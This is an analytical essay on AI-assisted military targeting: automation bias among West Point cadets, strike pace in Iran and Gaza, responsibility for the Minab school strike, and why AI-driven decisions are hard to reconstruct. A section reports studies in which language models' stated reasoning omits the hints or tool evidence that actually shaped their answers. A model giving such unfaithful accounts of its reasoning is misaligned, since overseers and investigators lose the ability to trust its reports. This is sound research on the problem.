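Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have studied this bias for decades, but rarely in soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

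Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture.

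| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, estimated for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the 3.9% makes both groups look more cautious than they were, because it is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice about one time in twelve.

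The practice scores call for caution because 52% is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this difference between the groups, but it can't fully account for the public sample not knowing what they were looking at.

Kahn and colleagues read the last row as "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to follow good automated advice, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The numbers don't support this well. There were 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have had it. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as algorithm-averse. Kahn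 and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging if the description is true, because an army would want its officers to take testing into account. But if a supplier overstates its test results, the officers who sensibly give those results the most weight will be misled the most.

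The cadets resemble the staff of a targeting cell in that they are future officers with some training in AI, and the experiment put them under time pressure. But only 45% of those invited took part, they risked nothing, and nobody demanded more aircraft from them. They made ten decisions in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, whereas targeting staff work long shifts. The largest difference may be the quality of the advice, which was wrong about half the time in the experiment. A long run of good recommendations gives people less reason to check the next one closely, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate.

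The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, that could mean failing to notice a clinic because no warning appeared on the map. For these reasons, the cadets' 8% is better evidence that training may help than of the error rate for officers at war. Kahn and colleagues cannot show that training caused the difference, and they want the experiment repeated with older officers and with the enlisted specialists who do much of this work.

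### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. In a sworn declaration for a lawsuit in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said more than 2,000 munitions were used against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. General Michael Kurilla, former head of US Central Command, has said the command built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

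Ten review teams working 24 hours a day would have 14,400 minutes a day between them (10 × 1,440), or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. They would have 28.8 minutes per target at the average pace of the first four days, and a little under three minutes at the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process.

The 14.4 minutes do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed a target. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were. More importantly, staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, though the Pentagon has not published how many, and may have spent days on some of the folders. On the first day, a reviewer may only have had to confirm that nothing had changed. That check still matters because a thorough folder can be out of date, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

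In Gaza, by comparison, 15,000 targets in 35 days works out to about 429 a day, which would have given ten teams more than half an hour for each. Abraham's source described spending 20 seconds on each. Such an average shows the most scrutiny that a given number of people could have provided, and they may have provided far less. It becomes more informative as a war goes on and the prepared targets run out, because staff then have to find, develop and check new ones at the same pace as the strikes.

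### Where the saved time goes

The case for AI in targeting is that it does the slow clerical work and leaves people more time to think. Palantir has built a check that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the no-strike list and any other data the commander selects. A second tool can scan aid workers' reports, photographs and social media for signs of civilians, and an analyst can confirm or reject what it finds. No human team could read all that material during a fast operation. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks such tools could help militaries improve their record.

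Human judgment is also a poor standard to protect for its own sake. Kahn and colleagues write that when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode the system. Bode counts the same disaster among the failures of people working with automated air defences. Both readings are fair, since requiring a human to decide did not save the passengers, though a better-designed exchange between crew and machine might have.

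An army can use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to process more targets. For example, a team working around the clock that takes six hours to assemble a target folder and one hour to check it would finish between three and four a day. If software cut the assembly to one hour, the team could spend six hours checking each target and keep its old pace, or it could keep the one-hour check and finish 12 a day. In the second case, the same error rate would produce three and a half times as many wrong targets each day.

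Reports from Gaza suggest that the IDF used the time AI saved to strike more targets rather than to check them more carefully. Spink cites the Washington Post's finding that the IDF used AI to keep up the rate of strikes after it had exhausted the list of targets it compiled before the war. An Israeli colonel told the Jerusalem Post that the military could now assemble targets faster than it attacked them, a surplus that could have allowed slower checks. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* likewise finds that the promise of fewer civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with what has emerged from Gaza. Palantir's tools may work as its engineers describe, but the benefit to civilians depends on a commander ordering that the time saved be used for checking.

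David Deptula, a retired general who directed air operations over Afghanistan, says planners told him that in 2015 it could take over 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. He blames policy, including a rule that required staff to be certain, for some strikes, that no civilians would be harmed. Faster software would not have removed that rule. He also expects thousands of targets a day in a war with China and doubts that anyone would use these checks for many of them.

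### A signature as evidence

Bode points out that governments have wanted a human involved for different purposes, such as catching errors, stopping the system in an emergency, slowing decisions down, or keeping someone accountable. An approval can keep someone accountable while failing at the other purposes. Investigators can identify who signed, and that person has a reason to be careful. This has some value even when the person had no time to judge the recommendation.

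A reviewer's approval provides control only if she rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. If she approves them all, 10% of the approved targets are wrong. If she rejects six of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects five of the right ones, she approves 89, of which four, or about 4.5%, are wrong. Refusals alone are weak evidence of control, because a reviewer who rejected ten recommendations at random would, on average, still approve a list that was 10% wrong.

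An army could measure how often reviewers catch bad recommendations. Airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a targeting cell could similarly insert target folders it knows to be wrong into exercises. For a particular strike, an investigator would want to know how long the reviewer had the file open, which sources she consulted that the software had not used, and what had happened to colleagues who rejected recommendations. Without such evidence, a signed approval shows who authorized the strike but not whether that person was in a position to prevent it.

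## The Minab school strike and responsibility for out-of-date data

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The missile seems to have hit its intended target. The planners' records listed the building as part of a naval base, so a reviewer who checked the strike plan only against those records would have found nothing wrong.

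### The building and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shares a block with naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. Just Security treats those naval buildings as a lawful target. The school building was once part of the same base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence went up to separate the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the school disappeared, and it gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

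A school next to or inside a base is still a civilian object unless someone uses it for military purposes. Hegseth alleged in March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, but none of the reported findings suggest that this happened at Minab.

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182, and those with a stated origin come from Iranian officials or state media. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 dead. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gave at least 168, and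 Iranian officials told the Times at least 175. The highest count, 182, comes from Iranian state media and consists of 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 had already circulated as the total number of dead, someone may have mistaken it for the number of children. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports call the school a girls' school.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Crust News reports two, while AP (2026), in its July reconstruction of the attack, reports at least one.

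### How the old entry survived

The Times reported the military's preliminary findings on 11 March. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the school building as a military target. Investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information.

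Up-to-date information about the site apparently did exist somewhere in the intelligence system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others later reviewed the building several times, but none updated the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

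In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the newsletter writer dolos offers a plausible explanation for the failed reviews. The military gives each installation in the database an identification number, and dolos assumes the whole compound had only one. If so, a reviewer checking whether the naval base was still there would have correctly answered yes without noticing that one building was no longer part of it.

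The age of the satellite pictures only partly explains the mistake. According to The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least two years and the play area was visible. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials said the reviewers should have compared images from different years. The article adds that without such a comparison, people working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That is true of someone who looked at the label or at a picture from before 2013, but someone who looked carefully at a 2019 picture without knowing the label might well have seen a school.

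CNN's reporting is more damaging to the commanders. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

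The reports do not make clear whether the Minab entry itself carried a warning or whether commanders knew only that many Iranian entries were old. It is also unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that vetting for first-day strikes would be unthinkable.

These accounts are fairly consistent, but nearly all of them come from unnamed officials, some of whom have an interest in the outcome. Intelligence staff look better if the commanders ignored a warning, and commanders look better if the agencies gave them bad data.

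### The unpublished inquiry

According to Cohen, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that Iran had done it. Hegseth then announced an investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. Officials told Reuters (2026) that it was an administrative inquiry, which can lead to disciplinary action.

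The general submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM kept it. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June senators added a clause to the draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the details. On 13 July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand for the findings.

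Cohen's sources said the military had also never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for a strike of such importance and attributed it to damage control. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage, and that it was taking time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Both explanations could be true, but the official's does not explain why CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviewed service members had said, when commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from it.

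According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the report had been nearly finished for months, but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released it.

### Whether AI was to blame

Investigators looked at AI early on, but officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human failure. Semafor's sources agreed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The dates support the officials' account, because the fence had gone up by 2016 and Project Maven began only in 2017. The entry was already wrong by then, so no AI system turned the school into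 a military target.

The completed report may take a different view. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* records that outside critics had already blamed overreliance on AI. They argue that fast software lets old entries lead to a strike before anyone has time to check them.

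That could happen even if the software made no mistakes. Suppose one entry in 50 is out of date and staff can recheck 100 entries a day. If forces strike 100 targets a day, staff can recheck every entry and catch the two that are out of date. If software helps forces strike 1,000 a day, 20 entries are out of date, and rechecking 100 at random will catch about two of them and miss the other 18. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces kept up a fast pace after the first day and had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. The former officials O'Connor interviewed said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

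In much of this dispute, people who blame the database are explaining why the entry was wrong, while people who blame AI are explaining why nobody caught it. The evidence about the database is much better. Nobody has published whether Maven or Claude proposed the school building as a target, whether the officers using Maven could see the databases' warnings, or what the investigators meant by "overreliance". They might have meant that staff assumed somebody had already checked a target because it was on a computer-generated list. If Cohen's sources are right, though, the commanders knew the data were old and chose to go ahead. They did not have to keep up the pace that software made possible.

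### The embassy in Belgrade

Out-of-date records contributed to a mistaken strike long before militaries used AI for targeting. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its officers had the agency's correct street address but used an unsuitable method to find it on a map, and they picked the wrong building. The military's databases should have revealed the error, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

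The CIA proposed no other target in the whole campaign, so the people involved did not have a thousand entries a day to check. This is evidence against the idea that more time alone would have saved the school, because several slow reviews can all fail if each relies on the same old data. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much other work. Shanahan makes a similar point now when he describes targeting as a neglected career.

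In 2000 the committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against an investigation. It thought the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because they had received "wrong information by officials of another agency". The committee was advising a prosecutor, not issuing a judgment, and it generally assumed that NATO's public explanations were honest. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

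Commanders in the Minab case will want to rely on this advice, and some of them may be entitled to. A commander who received a target folder from the DIA with no sign of a problem is in the same position as the leaders of 1999. Those leaders did not know that the information was unreliable, but Cohen's sources say that senior commanders in 2026 had warnings and bypassed them. The Times also reports that officers at CENTCOM are responsible for checking what the agencies send them, and that intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with newer imagery. A commander who knows that his own headquarters skipped that check cannot blame the whole failure on another agency.

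### Who answers for the old entry

The strongest official accusation so far comes from a UN fact-finding mission on Iran. In September 2026, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded the US had intentionally targeted the school building. The mission rejected the idea that the missile was meant for the base next door and missed. The reported American findings are consistent with the US aiming at the building on purpose, but not with it knowing that the building was a school.

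According to Crust News, the mission also wrote that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". That sounds like recklessness, which probably isn't enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. Calling the strike indiscriminate is also open to argument, because lawyers normally use that term for an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole district. A precise missile fired at one building doesn't fit that description well, unless firing without checking what the building is counts as not aiming at a military objective. The State Department said the report was not credible. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to argue that the mission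 sided with Tehran.

The mission's finding is also against a country, but only individuals can be imprisoned. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so for now any trial would most likely have to take place under American law. Nobody has published the names or exact roles of the people involved, and the analysis below depends on the press accounts being accurate.

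**The database manager** did not plan or decide on the attack, so the duty to take precautions did not apply to the manager. If everyone who used the data honestly believed it, there was also no crime for the manager to assist. A manager who knew that corrections were getting lost, and who could have fixed this or warned the users, still deserves considerable moral blame. If the manager asked for money to finish the replacement and superiors refused, most of that blame belongs to the superiors.

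The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 did more than anyone else in the reported account to prevent the strike. It would be unfair to blame this person for the missing link unless they knew about it and had another way to report the change. Those who later reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged have more to explain. But if they were civilian employees working in the United States, military courts would normally have no jurisdiction over them, and the realistic penalty would be losing their jobs.

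**The software integrator** is whoever connected the databases to the targeting software, whether a contractor, an official or a team of both. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database may not have been part of their task. Their share of the blame depends mostly on what officers saw on the screen. If the integrator let the software show a ten-year-old entry in the same way as one confirmed last week, or left out the databases' warnings, they helped to cause the mistake. If the warnings were there and officers clicked past them, the integrator has a good defence. The families would struggle to sue a contractor in either case, because the combat exception defeated the airliner victims' claims against the makers of Aegis.

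**The officer who waived verification** is the most exposed to blame. This officer knew the data might be wrong and accepted the risk, so responsibility depends on whether there was a good reason to do so. Surprise is a reason to hurry on the first day of a war, when leaders may flee and missile launchers may move. It is a weaker reason when the target is a fixed building on a naval base, which would not have moved while someone checked a new photograph. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it could have finished its checks first.

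Under American military law, a prosecutor could consider charges of dereliction of duty and, if the carelessness was serious enough, involuntary manslaughter, which covers killing through "culpable negligence". The defence would argue that a commander may decline vetting because it is optional. That argument is weaker against the separate expectation that CENTCOM's own officers will verify old data. The case would also depend heavily on whether the warning concerned this entry or Iranian targets in general. An officer who approves a list knowing that some of it is old accepts a less specific risk than one who reads that nobody has confirmed this building for ten years.

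**The approving commander** may be the same person who bypassed the warnings, since Cohen reports that the senior commanders who bypassed them also approved the strikes. If someone else approved the strike on the school and saw no warning, the Belgrade advice and the Rendulic rule both favour that commander. Command responsibility adds little unless the waiver was itself a crime. If it was, superiors who knew of it would have a duty to punish it or refer it to prosecutors, and they would probably have learned of it from the general's inquiry. Keeping the report from the public does not in itself breach this duty, because the military can discipline people in private, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether the military has done so.

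**The state** has the weakest defence. The analyst, the reviewers and the commanders all worked for the United States, so its responsibility does not depend on finding one person who knew everything. Even if a reasonable mistake can excuse a state, this one is hard to call reasonable. A US analyst had noticed the school seven years earlier, the play area was visible on Google Earth, and senior officers reportedly had warnings that the data were old. The United States had also made such mistakes more likely before the war. Bowman and colleagues report that the Pentagon had scaled back its office for protecting civilians, and ProPublica reports that it had sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths.

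The families have few ways to make the United States pay. When Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner shot down in 1988, it relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship to bring the case. The United States gave notice in 2018 that it was ending that treaty, which is no longer in force. The United States can still offer money voluntarily. After the Belgrade bombing, it gave China a detailed explanation within six weeks and agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Four months after the Minab strike, AP found that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

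## Why the path to a decision is hard to reconstruct

Reporters could work out from satellite pictures roughly when the entry for the Minab school became wrong, but not whether software had proposed the school as a target, because only the military's own records could show that. Just Security cites secrecy and the opacity of AI systems as reasons such decisions are hard to reconstruct. Even an investigator with every clearance would have trouble, because ordinary software does not keep much of the information she would need.

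Suppose an army bombs a fruit-packing shed on 3 May and kills seven people. Five linked systems contributed to the recommendation:

1. An image-recognition model scanned drone video and labelled two lorries outside the shed as missile carriers, with a score of 0.62.
2. A phone database matched a phone in the shed to an artillery officer, with a score of 0.70. Nobody had confirmed the entry for 14 months, and the phone company had since given the number to a packer.
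3. A fusion program, which combines reports from different sources, joined the two findings and marked the shed "high confidence" because two sources agreed.
4. A language model wrote the summary for the target folder, calling the shed a "confirmed" missile store of the officer's battery.
5. A ranking tool put the shed second on a list of 40 targets.

An analyst accepted the recommendation, and a major approved the strike after having the file open for four minutes. Six weeks later, an investigator got full access to all five systems.

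### Inputs and settings that have changed

The investigator starts with the phone database, where she finds the packer's name. A clerk rightly corrected the entry on 20 May, but the new value overwrote the old one, as happens in many working databases. The database therefore no longer connects the shed to an artillery officer. The drone video is gone too, because the unit deletes routine footage after 30 days.

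To show what the major saw, someone would have to save the major's screen or the exact data behind it. A complete archive of the data would not be enough, because a system like Maven may show different users different information. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. For live data, they recommend snapshots or recorded outputs, because no setting inside a model can stop a database entry from changing.

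The settings have changed as well. In April the brigade lowered the minimum score for displaying a detection from 0.70 to 0.60. In late May it raised the minimum back to 0.70 and installed a new version of the image model. If the investigator finds a copy of the video and runs it through the current system, the lorries score 0.31 and the shed never appears. She could wrongly conclude that somebody had added the shed by hand.

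An investigator who knows the model's name may still not know which version was used. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may change the model behind a name without telling users, though OpenAI supplies an identifier that helps track such changes. Unannounced changes are less likely at the Pentagon, which tests new versions of Claude before using them, but it also uses several suppliers. Besides Claude, xAI's Grok contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. An investigator examining a strike in that war would first have to find out which company's model was involved, if any.

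### Asking the same model again

The investigator next gives the language model the same request and gets a summary that calls the shed a "suspected" missile store. The analyst remembers the word "confirmed" and may be remembering correctly, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "confirmed" had a 30% chance and "suspected" had a 70% chance. A single rerun would probably produce "suspected" and make the analyst look careless. Ten reruns would have a 97% chance of producing "confirmed" at least once, but that would show only that the model could have written it.

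Hydari and Iqbal set out what an exact replay requires in a formula, here slightly simplified:

Y = D(P(S), R)

The model's output depends on its inputs, including the request, the retrieved documents and the data available at the time. It also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the procedure for choosing among them, and the state of the random-number generator. If all of these are the same, and the computer does the arithmetic in the same way, the model produces the same text.

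The arithmetic is a problem even when the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, which removes the random choice by making the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. In one of the lab's tests, described in the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different answers. All matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

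This happens because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round after each step. If a computer adds 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number, it may get 0, but if it subtracts the huge number from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Such tiny differences rarely change a choice the model was nearly certain about, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which would include "confirmed".

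Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a smaller model, though the first version of its fix cut the system's throughput by about 61.5%. A later project reduces this loss by applying the stricter method only to requests that need it.

An army can avoid most of this expense by saving the summary when the model writes it. Replay is still useful for finding out why the model wrote it. For example, an investigator can correct the phone entry, run the model many times, and see whether "confirmed" appears less often. The results can vary slightly between runs, but the investigator needs the original inputs and the original model.

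### How a guess becomes a fact

Each system in the chain passed on a conclusion and left out some of the reasons to doubt it. The summary claimed that the officer's battery kept missiles in the shed, which depended on both identifications being right. If the scores were accurate and the errors independent, the chance that both were right was about 43% (0.62 × 0.70). The fusion program replaced both scores with "high confidence" and dropped the date of the phone entry. The language model then changed "high confidence" to "confirmed". Nothing in the file the major saw indicated that the claim was more likely wrong than right.

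Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, describes the same process in civilian organisations. Somebody settles a doubtful question by assigning a status, such as "accepted", and later readers take the status to mean more than it did. He wants each record to state what the status does *not* establish. For the shed, that would mean recording that nobody had confirmed who was using the phone.

The investigator also has to join five separate logs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that this often fails because the logs are incomplete, lack a common structure, are stored in different places, and have no guarantee against tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the layer connecting the systems responsible for keeping such records consistent. In targeting, that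 operator may be a contractor, while the databases belong to intelligence agencies and the models to other companies.

Secrecy can stop investigators from tracing a decision across any of these boundaries. An agency may refuse to reveal where the phone match came from, and a supplier may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. Even a supplier that wants to help may be unable to. Anthropic, for example, could not read the Pentagon's prompts.

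### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

The investigator could ask the language model why it wrote "confirmed". It would almost certainly give a sensible answer, but that answer might not be faithful, meaning it might not reflect what drove the output. Nobody can yet observe a model's full reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these tests can give different results for different tasks and models, and describes validating them as an open problem.

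In one common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then add a hint such as the user's preferred answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

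Young also compared the working notes these models write before answering with the answers themselves. A keyword search found an admission in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the answers. The exact figures depend on the method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the gap is large enough that an army saving only the finished summary would probably lose many of the admissions.

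Another experiment more closely resembles the linked systems in the shed case. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's notes recorded a decision to do so. Every model recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Models also recorded it less often when given raw documents than when given a plain summary. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and message in seven of the 15, but in some of those this was partly because the notes became less complete when the evidence was in the message.

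The language model received the phone match from another system in much the same way. The comparison is loose, because adapting an answer to someone's politics is a different task from summarising intelligence. But it suggests that the notes are least complete where an investigator of linked systems most needs them.

Asking for reasons afterwards has its own problem, because the question itself produces reasons. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among several short profiles. In a pilot, the models gave a specific reason for rejecting a rival in 20.8% of cases unprompted and in 72.5% when asked. About 32% of the specific reasons were false on their face, citing the absence of a fact that the profile contained.

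Rastogi then tested whether the other reasons mattered by adding the missing fact to the rejected profile. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the model's choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. So the stated reasons had some connection to the choice, but the connection was not dependable.

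The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Other models predicted how each model would answer the second case, with and without seeing how it had explained its answer to the first. Seeing the explanations raised the predictions' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge.

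But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These findings are compatible because explanations can be useful on average and still leave out the one influence that mattered in a particular case. An investigator is examining a single strike already known to have gone wrong, so she should treat the model's explanation as a lead to check. If the model attributes "confirmed" to the phone match, she can test this by removing the match and running the request again many times, but only if somebody kept the inputs.

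### The major's reasons

The software recorded that the major clicked "approve" but not why. The investigator can interview him, but the major now knows that the shed was full of packers and that his career may depend on his answer. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate account written later from a rationalisation. American courts that review government agencies judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and treat new reasons with suspicion. An army could adopt the same rule for inquiries, but it would first have to require officers to write their reasons down.

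It is harder to establish whether the major would have chosen the shed without the software, because a log records only what happened. The answer matters for prevention, because if he would have picked the shed anyway, a better image model would not have saved the packers. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska went further at a conference session reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), arguing that it becomes impossible to separate the influence of people and machines on such decisions.

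For a single strike she is probably right, but an army could measure the influence across many strikes. It could ask analysts to assess some targets before they see the recommendation, as the West Point cadets did with aircraft, and count how often they change their minds after seeing it. That would take time and would still miss part of the effect, because the software also influences which targets analysts look at. The analyst in the shed case might have rejected the building if she had judged it without the recommendation, but without the software she would probably never have looked at it.

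### The minimum record

The investigator can establish who approved the strike, when, and how long the file was open, but most of the other information is missing. The middle column of the table assumes typical business logs, which record events and results but not their context.

| Question about the shed | Ordinary logs | What the army should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| What did the systems receive? | References to a deleted video and a changed database entry | A frozen copy of the inputs |
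| How old was the information? | The date of the search | The date someone last confirmed each entry |
| Which software produced the result? | Product names | Model versions, thresholds, prompts and other settings |
| What did each system conclude? | "High confidence", second place | Every output, with its source and score |
| What else could staff have chosen? | Nothing | The other 39 targets, in the order shown |
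| How closely did anyone check? | File open for four minutes | Time spent and sources opened, for the analyst as well |
| Did anyone disagree? | The final approval | Every refusal, change and override |
| Why did the major approve? | Nothing | His reasons, written before the strike |

Several designs for civilian systems have similar lists of what to record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a six-part minimum record that includes human overrides and the timing of events. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) links each claim in a document to the evidence for it, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved it. With such links in the target summary, a reader could have traced the word "confirmed" to the 14-month-old phone entry in a few clicks. The military AI bills before Congress give little guidance on what such a record must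 contain.

The alternatives are easy to overlook. If the other 39 targets included a missile store that two people had recently confirmed, the major's choice of the shed looks much worse than if the shed was the best target on a poor list.

### What full logging can and cannot do

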